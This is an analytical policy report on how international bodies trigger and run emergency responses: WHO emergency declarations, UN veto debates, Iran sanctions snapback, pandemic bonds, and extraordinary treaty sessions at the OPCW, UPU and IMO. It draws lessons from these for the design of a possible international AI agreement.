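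Tedros took more responsibility himself over mpox. The committee advised against a declaration in June 2022 and could not agree at its second meeting, on 21 July. Channels TV's *Monkeypox how a global health emergency is decided* (2022) reported that Tedros then had to make the decision alone. He declared a PHEIC two days after the meeting. This did not overrule the committee, since it had given him no agreed advice. In 2026 he went further and did not wait for the committee to meet.

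### Is a yes-or-no alarm too crude?

Under the original Regulations, an event either was a PHEIC or was not. When a committee advised that an event was not one, governments could easily conclude that there was little to worry about, even if its members had disagreed or asked for close monitoring. A committee that reviewed the Regulations after COVID-19 proposed a "World Alert and Response Notice" for events just below the threshold. The notice would have set out the WHO's risk assessment and the action required of each country.

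According to Dolea, the secretariat replies that announcing a committee meeting is already an alert. This is partly true, since such meetings are rare enough for health ministries to notice. But the announcement doesn't include advice on what to do, which the proposed notice was meant to provide.

The pandemic emergency adds a level at the top of the alert system, but the reviewers wanted one lower down, where early action costs least. The new level could also weaken the PHEIC, because governments might start waiting for the highest alert before they act. A PHEIC is now the WHO's "second-highest level of alert", as Health Policy Watch's *WHO Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* described it.

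Each additional alert level gives governments something else to dispute, and frequent low-level warnings may lose their effect. These are reasons to use a lower level sparingly, but not strong reasons to have none.

### Closed meetings and political pressure

The committee deliberates in private. *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, by Mullen, Potter and colleagues, examined complaints that committees' reasoning was opaque and inconsistent with the Regulations. Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein later studied 101 committee statements in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* They found that the statements had become more detailed and structured since COVID-19, but recommended a standard interpretation of the PHEIC criteria, which committees still lack.

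The WHO has answered part of this criticism. Its statements now follow a single template, and the committee's final report includes dissenting views without naming those who hold them. Anonymity seems a fair compromise, because experts who work for a government can disagree with that government more freely, while outsiders can still see that the committee was divided and why. Leaving the criteria vague would be harder to defend, because standardising them would not expose anyone to pressure.

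Governments can also put pressure on the Director-General, who depends on them for information, access and money. Critics have accused the WHO of deferring to China in January 2020. Such deference could explain the committee's hesitation that month, but so could honest doubt about a new disease with few known cases abroad. The rules give some protection, since the affected country cannot delay the meeting or veto the result. The 2026 case did little to test this protection, because both affected countries agreed there was an emergency.

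Article 12 also leaves room for pressure, because it requires the Director-General to weigh the risk of interference with international traffic without specifying whether that risk counts for or against declaring a PHEIC. It could be a reason to declare early, so that governments coordinate instead of closing borders one by one, or a reason to hold back, because the declaration itself might prompt them to close their borders. A government worried about its exports could argue for holding back while appearing to discuss public health.

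### Travel bans and the cost of reporting

In November 2021 scientists in southern Africa identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus. Within days, Britain, the European Union, the United States and others restricted travel from the region. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for good science. If a country loses tourists and trade because it reported an outbreak, the next government to detect one has a reason to wait, test again or say nothing.

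In 2026 the WHO tried from the first day to prevent such restrictions. In its statement of 17 May, it told countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, because people would then use unmonitored informal crossings. Countries imposed restrictions anyway. On 8 June Tedros visited Kampala and asked governments to reconsider them, arguing that Uganda was reporting openly and that the measures hurt its economy without doing much against the disease (allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026)). Uganda had 19 confirmed cases and called the limits on air travel unfair, according to New Vision's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026).

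Uganda also restricted travel, closing its border with the Congo, and Tedros asked it to reconsider, according to The Jerusalem Post. In October it tightened its controls further. By then Uganda was free of Ebola, but two travellers who had passed through it had tested positive on reaching Kenya and Nigeria. Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026) reports that Uganda barred everyone who had been in the Congo from transiting and threatened to prosecute people who crossed the border by unauthorised routes. ABC News' *Uganda tightens Ebola border controls* (2026) adds that Uganda was reinforcing an existing rule that Ugandans returning from the Congo must spend 21 days in quarantine at their own expense.

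Uganda had understandable reasons to restrict travel from the Congo, even as it objected to other countries' restrictions on itself. The recommended screening had missed at least two infected travellers, and a government answers to its own public if the disease returns. A country that closes its border may gain some protection, but it also discourages countries from reporting future outbreaks, which harms everyone. Advice alone is therefore unlikely to stop travel bans, even by governments that have suffered from them.

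It is hard to tell how often governments hide outbreaks for this reason, because successful concealment leaves no record. South Africa and Uganda kept reporting after other countries restricted travel, so the threat of restrictions doesn't always stop governments from reporting. But both had already made their outbreaks public, so they had less to gain from silence than a government that has found only a single suspicious cluster of cases.

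The Regulations offer a reporting government some protection. Early notifications are largely confidential, the WHO must offer help, and unofficial reports make concealment less likely to succeed. But governments have not accepted a firm limit on one another's border measures. During the negotiations on the 2024 amendments, some proposed tightening Article 43, but the only change adopted lets the Director-General help the countries concerned talk to each other.

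A government that reported a dangerous malfunction at one of its AI companies would run a similar risk, because other countries could respond by banning the company's products. Parties to an AI agreement could promise not to impose such bans solely because of a report, while keeping the right to act on evidence of danger. But the promise would need more force than WHO travel advice, which governments ignored within weeks in 2026.

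## Can a rule or a number set off a response without anyone asking?

The WHO's Director-General can declare an emergency without a vote, but he still has to decide and answer for the decision. An automatic trigger, whether an event or a number, removes that decision, which should make the response faster and spare governments from having to accuse one another. The UN's veto rule, the sanctions clause of the Iran nuclear deal and the World Bank's pandemic bonds each automated some part of a response. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General proposed a much broader trigger for global crises, but member states removed it from the agreement they adopted the following year.

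### A debate after every veto

Liechtenstein proposed the veto rule, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 April 2022. The United Nations record of the meeting lists 83 co-sponsors, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, three of the five countries whose vetoes would set off a debate under the rule.

China and Russia first triggered the rule a month later, on 26 May, when they vetoed tighter sanctions on North Korea. The Assembly held its debate on 8 June, within the limit of ten working days. Arrocha Olabuenaga's *Introductory Note to G.A. Res. 76/262* calls it a great step forward for accountability. The United Nations' *General Assembly Holds Landmark Debate on Security Council’s Veto of Draft Text* describes a less united meeting, where speakers also disagreed about North Korea itself.

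The rule has been reliable. The United Nations' *General Assembly Delegates Demand Overhaul of Security Council Veto*, a record of a 2025 debate, counts 17 vetoes and 17 meetings. The Assembly's president, Baerbock (2026), opened the 21st meeting on 16 April 2026, nine days after vetoes of a draft resolution on the Strait of Hormuz.

It is harder to show that the debates change anything. Delegates in 2025 said the rule had increased scrutiny and given countries outside the Council a stronger voice. Liechtenstein's ambassador, Wenaweser (2026), noted that the Council's annual report had included a chapter on the veto for the third year. A Russian diplomat dismissed the resolution as self-promotion, according to UN News' *General Assembly debates Security Council's rising veto use* (2024). Speaking for the United Arab Emirates, Alajeeli (2026) welcomed a fall in vetoes between 2024 and 2025,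 but the fall could simply reflect which drafts came to a vote.

In November 2026 the Assembly debated a Russian veto on Western Sahara. The veto had ended a UN mission after 35 years, and a debate could not restore it. In *Beyond the Veto*, Gaston (2026) looks to precedents for ways the Assembly could do more.

The rule also applies only when a permanent member casts a veto. If the sponsors drop their draft because a member threatens to veto it, there is no vote and therefore no debate.

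### Snapback: sanctions that return unless the Council acts

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the UN lifted sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The other participants wanted to be able to restore the sanctions even if Russia or China used its veto. The deal therefore included a "snapback" mechanism, which Security Council resolution 2231 made part of UN law.

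Security Council Report (2025), an independent research organisation, describes two stages. A participant that believes another is in "significant non-performance" can take the complaint to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to resolve it, possibly with the help of foreign ministers and an advisory board. If that fails, the participant can notify the Security Council. The sanctions then return after 30 days unless the Council adopts a resolution to continue the relief. If no member proposes such a resolution within ten days, the Council's president must do so.

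Normally a permanent member can veto new sanctions. Under this mechanism, the Council must pass a resolution to keep sanctions from returning, so a single permanent member that wants them back can veto that resolution.

On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) started the 30-day period. They stated in their letter (E3, 2025) that each was acting individually, since any one of them could have done it alone. According to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*, they offered to use that time to negotiate an extension of the mechanism, which was due to expire in October. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that Russia proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months. The Council did not extend the sanctions relief, and six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 came back into force at 20:00 New York time on 27 September, according to an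 E3 statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office.

The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) called the notification unlawful, arguing that the Europeans had violated the deal's procedure for resolving disputes. The Europeans relied on paragraph 11 of resolution 2231, under which a participant's notification starts a 30-day period. Iran's argument mattered because a fresh complaint to the joint commission on 28 August could have taken until 2 October, and the 30 days would then have run until 1 November, after the mechanism had expired.

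The countdown continued while governments argued, as the drafters had intended. But an automatic procedure cannot make states cooperate with its result. A year later, China and Russia vetoed a US-backed panel of experts on the sanctions. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the Assembly met on 1 October 2026 to examine that veto, so one automatic rule led to a debate about enforcing another. The sanctions had returned, but setting up the panel still required a new Council decision, which a veto could block.

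Snapback also began with an accusation, based on one government's belief that another had broken its promises, and only the steps after that were automatic. The severity of the consequence raised the stakes. Al-Monitor noted that Iran had threatened to respond by leaving the NPT, which would end the IAEA's legal authority to oversee Iran's nuclear sites.

### Pandemic bonds: a payout set off by numbers

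The World Bank launched its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after money had been slow to reach West Africa during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. The following year it arranged up to $425 million of insurance by selling bonds to investors and making similar contracts, called swaps, with insurers. In return for high interest, investors risked losing some or all of their money, which would go to the world's poorest countries if an outbreak met certain conditions. The riskier bonds paid 11.5%, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020).

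An independent company, AIR Worldwide, checked the conditions using WHO data, so neither the bank nor an affected government decided whether to pay. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the conditions for a coronavirus:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank.
- At least two countries had 20 or more deaths each.
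- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases.
- Cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially.

The insurance also covered Ebola, but it paid nothing for the epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 to 2020. GlobalCapital reported 3,243 cases and 2,169 deaths while that epidemic was still under way. A World Bank official told the journalist Strohecker that a payout required a set number of confirmed cases or deaths in more than one country, and almost all the deaths were in the Congo. The virus had reached Goma, a large Congolese city on the Rwandan border. The WHO's Director-General could weigh the risk of further spread when he declared a PHEIC, but a payout from the bonds depended only on spread that had already happened.

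The facility also had a "cash window", from which a steering body could release donors' money for outbreaks that did not meet the conditions. The window paid $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the Congo, including $50 million in 2019 for the larger one. It could pay within days of the steering body's approval.

COVID-19 did meet the conditions, but slowly. In the table, the official start date of 31 December 2019 comes from Euromoney, and the dates of the deaths in China and Iran come from Freethink's *Why aren’t the World Bank’s pandemic bonds helping fight COVID-19?*

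| Date in 2020 | Days after the official start | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | 23 | China passes 20 deaths |
| 30 January | 30 | The WHO declares a PHEIC |
| 27 February | 58 | Iran becomes the second country with 20 deaths |
| 24 March | 84 | The 12-week waiting period ends |
| 31 March | 91 | The outbreak first meets the growth condition |
| 17 April | 108 | AIR Worldwide reports that the outbreak meets every condition |
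| 27 April | 118 | The steering body divides $195.84 million among 64 countries |
| 30 September | 274 | The last of the money has reached them |

The growth condition also caused a delay. AIR Worldwide could calculate a week's growth only once it had the following week's data, and it then needed a few more days to report. On 14 April Euromoney was still reporting that the bonds had not paid out because the outbreak had failed the growth test, but AIR Worldwide soon found that the outbreak had met the test from 31 March.

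*World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020), by the Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the World Bank, called the facility slow and late. The bank replied, in effect, that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, 0.62% of the world total, when the outbreak met the conditions. That was a reasonable reply about the countries it was insuring, but the facility was meant to help them act before an outbreak grew, and the steering body divided the money 88 days after the WHO had declared an emergency.

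GlobalCapital describes a complaint that the conditions favoured bondholders over the people who needed the money. Investors had an interest in strict conditions that nobody could reinterpret after an outbreak began, and looser ones would have cost the donors more. The insurance paid out $195.84 million, more than the $107.2 million donors paid in premiums, but only because a pandemic came before the bonds matured in July 2020. The World Bank did not renew the bonds, and the facility closed in April 2021.

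### The Emergency Platform that states would not accept

In 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an "Emergency Platform" for crises that affect much of the world and several sectors at once, such as a pandemic or a major cyberattack. It would be a set of procedures for bringing together governments, international bodies, companies and experts. He wanted it to start automatically when a crisis was large enough.

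His more detailed proposal, the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), kept the word "automatically" but gave the decision to the Secretary-General. He would first consult the President of the General Assembly, the relevant national authorities and others, then weigh how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was and whether existing bodies could handle it. The proposal set no numerical thresholds, so it was closer to the WHO's system, which relies on an official's judgement, than to a pandemic bond. The automatic part would mainly have been his authority to act without asking the Assembly each time.

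Many governments liked the general idea, but some were wary from the start. The G77 (2023), a large group of developing countries speaking together with China, complained that it had received the proposal only a week before the first discussion. Hoffman (2024), in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform*, describes the main objections:

- The definition might favour rich countries, because a crisis might count as global only when it hurt them.
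- An official could use the platform to interfere in a country's internal affairs.
- It would duplicate the work of existing UN agencies.
- The Secretary-General could already convene governments, and any greater power would require amending the UN Charter.
- A temporary emergency arrangement might become permanent.

Critics also disagreed about how to make the trigger fairer. Some wanted fixed measurements so that politics would not decide which crises counted. Guterres had avoided fixed measurements because he thought they could mislead, and some critics warned that national averages could hide the suffering of vulnerable groups.

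Negotiators weakened the text in stages. In May 2024 the draft of the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on UN reform, asked the Secretary-General to convene emergency platforms in future crises. By July it asked him only to develop procedures for them, including criteria for starting and ending them. In early September, Hoffman still expected states to agree to some kind of mechanism. But the 13 September draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) no longer mentioned emergency platforms.

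Pakistan objected even to the remaining provision, on behalf of a group that included China, Cuba and Russia, according to Lynch (2024) in *UNGA 79 special edition*. The Assembly adopted the Pact on 22 September anyway. In the final text, the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024), states uphold the Secretary-General's role in convening them and ask him to "consider approaches" to global shocks "within existing authorities". They add that an armed conflict is not by itself such a shock. UN officials completed an internal paper by mid-2025 and planned to consult governments later that year, according to the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*.

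The veto rule was easier to accept because governments knew exactly when it would apply and that only a debate would follow. The Emergency Platform would have required them to trust a future Secretary-General's judgement about crises that nobody could yet describe. Negotiators also wanted consensus on the whole Pact, which gave a few objectors more influence than they would have had in a vote.

### What a fixed rule can detect

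Fixed rules work best for formal acts by governments, such as casting a veto or giving notice of withdrawal from a treaty, because nobody needs to investigate whether the act happened. But a government can often get a similar result without the formal act, as Russia did when it suspended the CFE Treaty instead of leaving it.

Numerical triggers can work for familiar dangers if someone independent can take the measurements quickly. The World Bank worked with the WHO to choose its trigger conditions using records of past outbreaks, but they still missed one of the worst Ebola epidemics on record. Designers of a trigger for a new danger have much less history to work from, which is a particular problem for any numerical measure of AI capability. A count of confirmed harm also tends to come late, because the harm must first happen and be recorded in official statistics.

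A fixed rule can easily miss an event that is serious for reasons its drafters did not foresee. Catching such events takes judgement, which brings delays and political pressure. The World Bank's facility used both fixed rules and judgement, and its cash window helped the Congo when the insurance did not. An agreement could likewise include a short list of automatic triggers and let officials or parties call a meeting in other cases.

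How broad a trigger states will accept also depends on the response it sets off. A false alarm that leads only to a meeting does relatively little harm, so states can accept a broad trigger. If the same trigger imposed sanctions or moved large sums of money, they would probably insist on conditions so strict that it fired too late. It is therefore safer to automate the meeting and let the parties decide on penalties.

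## What can an extraordinary session legally decide?

A rule can guarantee that governments meet soon after an event, but they can decide only what the treaty already allows. Almost any session can condemn a government, recommend a course of action or give the secretariat a new task. Changing what every party must do at home is much harder, and even the simplified procedures usually take months. In October 2025 an extraordinary session at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adjourned while its members were still arguing over how their decision would become binding.

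### Seven outcomes, from weakest to strongest

| Outcome | Whom it binds | When | National ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Nobody | Never | No |
| Recommendation | Nobody | Never | No |
| Instruction to the secretariat | The organisation's staff | At once, if there is money | No |
| Change to a technical annex | All parties, or all that do not opt out | Usually after months | No |
| Suspension of a party's rights | The party concerned | Usually at once | No |
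| New treaty | States that join it | When enough have joined | Usually |
| Amendment | Usually only parties that accept it | When enough have accepted | Usually |

An instruction to the secretariat can achieve more than its place in the table suggests. If governments have already promised to admit inspectors or answer questions, the staff can then act on those promises. The OPCW's 2018 instruction to identify attackers in Syria worked this way, though it passed by a vote rather than by consensus and, as CBW Events notes, caused political damage.

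Suspending a party's rights does not require ratification, because the party accepted the possibility when it joined. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for suspension. Because the NPT does not, its parties would have to rely on general treaty law, which requires all the other parties to agree.

A session can adopt a new treaty, but adoption doesn't bind any government. Each government decides later whether to join, and many need their parliament's approval first. The 1986 nuclear accident conventions took effect quickly because a government could join by signature alone.

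Similarly, an amendment usually binds only the parties that have accepted it. Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties, applies this rule unless the original treaty provides otherwise. Parties to the same agreement may therefore have different obligations.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does provide otherwise. Under Article XV, an amendment needs yes votes from a majority of all parties (97 of 193) and none against. Every state that voted yes must then ratify it. The amendment binds all parties, including those that abstained, 30 days after the last of these states ratifies. A government can therefore hold up an amendment indefinitely by voting yes and not ratifying. An amendment conference also cannot open until 60 days after the parties receive the text, so a special session that must open within 30 days cannot serve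 as one.

### Agenda, majorities and implied powers

The request that calls a session also limits what the session can decide. An OPCW special session, for example, normally considers only the items in the request, so governments that want a particular decision need to word the item broadly enough to cover it. Even if the request covers a change to a treaty's text or lists, such proposals often have separate notice periods.

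The majority required can depend on which document the session would change. At the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency for international mail, an amendment to the Constitution needs two-thirds of all members with voting rights, according to the Centre for International Law's *1874 Constitution of the Universal Postal Union* (2026). The threshold was much lower for the payment rules that members changed in 2019. According to the UPU's *FAQ*, half of the voting members represented at the meeting had to be present, and a simple majority of those could pass a proposal.

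Some members may have no vote. At the 2025 shipping session, only the 108 of 176 IMO members that were parties to the relevant treaty annex could vote on amending it, according to ENGINE's report *US ramps up pressure but hope lingers at the IMO*.

No treaty lists every task that a session might assign. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the United Nations also has powers that its Charter does not mention, called implied powers, if they are essential to its duties. The Court showed the limits of such powers in 1996, when it declined to answer the WHO's question about whether using nuclear weapons was legal. The judges accepted that the WHO could deal with the health effects of these weapons but held that the legality of their use was outside the organization's field.

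Implied powers can therefore support an inquiry into something the treaty already bans, which is roughly what supporters argued at the OPCW in 2018. They are a weak basis for placing new duties on governments.

### The Montreal Protocol: binding everyone without ratification

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits on ozone-damaging chemicals without asking their parliaments. Article 2.9 allows them to "adjust" the production and consumption limits for chemicals that the treaty already controls. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no party can opt out.

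The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. That majority must include more than half of the voting developing countries that receive extra time to comply and more than half of the other voting parties, so neither group can impose stricter limits on the other.

In September 2007 the parties used this power to bring forward by ten years the phase-out of HCFCs, a family of refrigerant gases. The change took effect the following May. Adding a new family of chemicals, however, requires an amendment. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016 to control HFCs, another family of refrigerants. It entered into force in January 2019, and only for the parties that had ratified it.

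The adjustment procedure is still slow for an emergency. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it, even if that meeting is extraordinary. An adjustment then takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice of it, unless they choose a different date.

### The Novichok listings: 27 months after Salisbury

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar shortcut for its lists of chemicals. The parties first used it after the Salisbury attack, to add Novichoks to Schedule 1, the list with the strictest controls. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) describes this as the first change made to the treaty. Most of the dates below come from the decisions reprinted in Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023).

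| Date | Days after the attack | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | 0 | Attack in Salisbury |
| 16 October 2018 | 226 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose listing two Novichok families |
| 29 November 2018 | 270 | Russia submits its own proposal |
| 14 January 2019 | 316 | The Executive Council recommends the first proposal |
| April 2019 | About 400 | Russia objects |
| 24 September 2019 | 569 | Russia submits a narrower proposal |
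| 27 November 2019 | 633 | The Conference adopts both proposals by consensus |
| 10 December 2019 | 646 | The Director-General notifies the parties |
| 7 June 2020 | 826 | The listings take effect |

More than seven months passed before anyone made a proposal. The Executive Council then acted quickly, considering both proposals at meetings outside its regular sessions. If no party had objected within 90 days of the Council's recommendation, the first proposal would have passed without a vote and could have taken effect in October 2019. Russia's objection sent it to the full Conference, which delayed it by about eight months.

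A single objection can delay a listing but cannot block it, because the Conference may decide by a two-thirds vote. That gave Russia a reason to compromise. Costanzi and Koblentz write that Russia offered to merge the proposals, but the other sponsors insisted on separate decisions. Russia eventually dropped a group of chemicals that the OPCW's staff thought did not meet the criteria, and both proposals then passed without opposition.

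The changes bound every party without ratification, as the Director-General confirmed in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). OPCW (2020) gives 7 June 2020 as the date they all took effect. But Canada's official treaty series lists them as in force for Canada only from 5 February 2021, so governments may not always treat such changes as automatically in force at home.

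Members could probably have moved faster under the existing rules. After an objection, the Conference decides "at its next session", which Article XV does not require to be a regular session. A third of the members could therefore have called a special session in spring 2019. The Conference can also shorten the 180-day wait.

The listings were less urgent than the dates suggest, because the Convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Listing a chemical adds duties to declare it and accept inspections. The wait still mattered for those duties, because a government did not have to declare a facility it dismantled before the listings took effect. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the research centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, Novichoks were first developed. A long delay before a new control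 applies gives a government time to remove what inspectors would have wanted to see.

### The postal session of September 2019

Post offices pay one another for delivering mail from abroad, at rates that the UPU's members set. The United States complained that these rates favoured some countries, especially China, and underpaid its own postal service. The White House adviser Peter Navarro put the cost at about $500 million a year. On 17 October 2018 the UPU received formal notice that the United States would leave in one year.

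The next regular Congress was due in August 2020, and any new rates it agreed would have applied from January 2022. Calling an Extraordinary Congress sooner required the support of two-thirds of the 192 members. The UPU collected the necessary 128 postal ballots by June 2019. The session opened in Geneva on 24 September, 23 days before the American withdrawal would have taken effect.

Members had three prepared options and could amend them. On the first day they voted 78 to 57 against the option the United States preferred, according to *United States Remains in the Universal Postal Union* (2020), an account in an American international law journal. That option would have let every country set its own rates immediately. The next day they adopted a compromise by acclamation. It let countries receiving more than 75,000 tonnes of letter post a year set their own rates from 1 July 2020, with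 protection for developing countries that handle little mail (UPU 2019). The United States then revoked its notice of withdrawal (UPU, *US officially revokes intent to withdraw from Postal Union*, 2019).

The members put the deal into a protocol dated 26 September. It entered into force on 1 January 2020, 97 days later, without waiting for national ratifications. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Second Additional Protocol to the Universal Postal Convention* shows that the Netherlands applied it provisionally from that day and became fully bound in May 2021, and that Belgium ratified in 2022 and Albania in 2025.

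The UPU Constitution, as revised in 2021, makes this order explicit. Changes take effect on the date the Congress chooses, and members ratify them "as soon as possible". The position of a member that never ratifies is less clear, because the Constitution also treats the postal rules as binding on all members.

The threat to leave clearly influenced the timetable and probably the result. But members could respond at the session because the payment rules were in a document they could change by simple majority, and because officials had spent the previous months drafting options. Without either of these conditions, members might have met in time but had nothing to adopt.

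### The shipping session that adjourned for a year

The IMO has more experience than most organisations in changing rules without ratification. Amendments to its early treaties took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted them. The IMO's *Conventions* records that none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 to its 1960 safety treaty, SOLAS, received enough acceptances. The IMO therefore switched to "tacit acceptance", under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

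In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved a draft "Net-Zero Framework" for shipping, which produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The framework would limit emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. The committee planned to adopt it at an extraordinary session from 14 to 17 October 2025, as an amendment to Annex VI of MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships.

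During the session, the United States asked for a return to explicit acceptance. *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*, in Lloyd's List, reports that Saudi Arabia and other opponents of the framework supported the request, while most of the countries that spoke wanted to keep the usual procedure. With 108 parties, 36 objections would stop an amendment under tacit acceptance, while explicit acceptance would require 72 governments to send in their approval. Under either procedure, countries with half the world's shipping tonnage could also block the amendment.

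The Americans argued that such a divisive measure should go through the slower procedure of explicit acceptance. Supporters replied, with some justification, that the draft depended on tacit acceptance. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, explains in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that the text contained fixed dates starting just after the 16 months that the tacit procedure would take. Under explicit acceptance, some of the rules might have applied from dates that had already passed.

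The members never voted on the acceptance procedure or the framework. On the last day Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships. Opponents needed only a simple majority to adjourn and so prevent a vote, while adoption would have required two-thirds of the parties voting, or 71 if the same 106 states had taken part.

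The adjournment also delayed matters unrelated to the carbon price. BIMCO mentions three uncontroversial amendments bundled with the framework, including one on a low-emission zone in the north-east Atlantic. The *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, adds that the discussions would have no official record until the session reconvened and finished.

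The framework survived the committee's regular meeting in spring 2026, which the shipping news site gCaptain described as having two blocs of similar size. The organisers then set aside 4 December 2026 for the extraordinary session to resume. On 30 November they gave that day to the regular committee instead, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). Before the meeting, several delegations had argued that compulsory payments fell outside Annex VI, but the IMO's lawyers had already advised that the parties could choose to include them.

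The session therefore did not resume. Members instead agreed on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned. The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a vote would make the rules harder to carry out.

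The outline is also weaker. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces two sets of emissions targets with one, which would split into two at an unspecified date. Shipping companies that missed their targets could invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a fund. Tonga warned that the outline merely postponed the main disputes to the next session.

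The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) attributes the opposition to "a handful of countries", but 57 states voted for the delay in 2025. Some of them may have wanted more time without opposing a carbon price.

### Powers a session would need in advance

None of these four procedures changed governments' obligations within days. The fastest, at the UPU, took 97 days after the session ended, and months of preparation came first. An AI agreement that lets parties meet within two weeks but leaves them with ordinary amendment rules would mostly produce statements. To act within days, a session would need the treaty to give it several powers from the start:

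- to order an inspection or demand information, and to spend money already set aside for it
- to change a number in a technical annex, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model, with almost immediate effect
- to suspend a party's rights for a short period while an inquiry continues
- to shorten the notice periods for proposals in an emergency

A session could not use these powers to create a new kind of obligation, such as a ban on an activity the treaty does not mention. Governments would instead have to amend the treaty or apply a new text provisionally, as the Netherlands did with the postal protocol.

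An obvious objection is that states will not hand over such powers, least of all the states with the most advanced AI, and the shipping dispute supports it. The committee that approved the framework in April 2025 also adopted routine rules on certifying ships' engines under the tacit acceptance procedure, to take effect on 1 March 2027, according to IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-third session*. Opponents challenged the same procedure six months later, when it would have put a price on carbon. The economic stakes of a limit on training AI models would make it more like the carbon price than the engine rules, even if it looks like a technical standard.

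National law can also be an obstacle. In 2006 a US appeals court ruled, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on the pesticide methyl bromide were not law that American courts could enforce. The judges saw constitutional problems in letting an international body make binding rules after the Senate had approved the treaty. Congress could address this by writing that power into the law implementing an AI agreement, but would have to do so before an emergency.

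States have delegated real power when its limits were clear. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments cover only listed chemicals, and either main group of countries can block them. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes its most sensitive inspection rules from the simplified procedure. An AI agreement could go further and make emergency limits lapse after, say, 90 days unless the parties confirmed them by the ordinary procedure. The objection is strong against permanent limits that a majority can impose, but weaker against a short pause that ends automatically. Even a short pause could be expensive for a company partway through training a model, so the leading AI states would probably still want a veto or a high voting threshold.

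Whatever powers states give an extraordinary session, the treaty should specify how its decisions take effect. MARPOL allows both tacit and explicit acceptance, so opponents of the shipping framework, who were already debating its merits, could also dispute which procedure should apply. An emergency session would have even less time to settle that dispute.

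## How are emergency meetings politicised, and what do false alarms cost?

A session can follow every rule on thresholds, deadlines and majorities and still do harm, or fail to happen when it should. Four failures recur:

- A government calls a meeting to accuse a rival in public, with weak evidence or little interest in the answer.
- A government under suspicion calls a meeting to deflect attention from its own conduct.
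- Governments meet on the same subject so often that the meetings lose their force.
- An emergency happens and nobody calls a meeting.

An emergency meeting can be legitimate even if its purpose is to accuse a state. The sponsors of the OPCW's June 2018 session wanted investigators to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and the investigators later found good evidence against the Syrian air force. Motives are hard to prove. Russia called an OPCW meeting on the Salisbury poisoning in April 2018, before the laboratory results were ready, and Canada considered this an abuse, while Russia considered it self-defence.

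### Who gets a special session at the Human Rights Council

The UN Human Rights Council held 39 special sessions between 2006 and November 2026. The table below counts them by subject. The first 33 come from a list by the UNOG Library, the UN's library in Geneva, and the later ones from Norway's *Special Sessions of the Human Rights Council*, UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Calls for Urgent Inquiry into Recent Alleged Violations* (2025) and the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 39th Special Session of the Human Rights Council* (2026).

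| Subject | Sessions | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Israel (Palestinian territories and the 2006 Lebanon war) | 9 | 2006 (three), 2008, 2009 (two), 2014, 2018, 2021 |
| Syria | 5 | 2011 (three), 2012, 2016 |
| Sudan | 4 | 2006, 2021, 2023, 2025 |
| Myanmar | 3 | 2007, 2017, 2021 |
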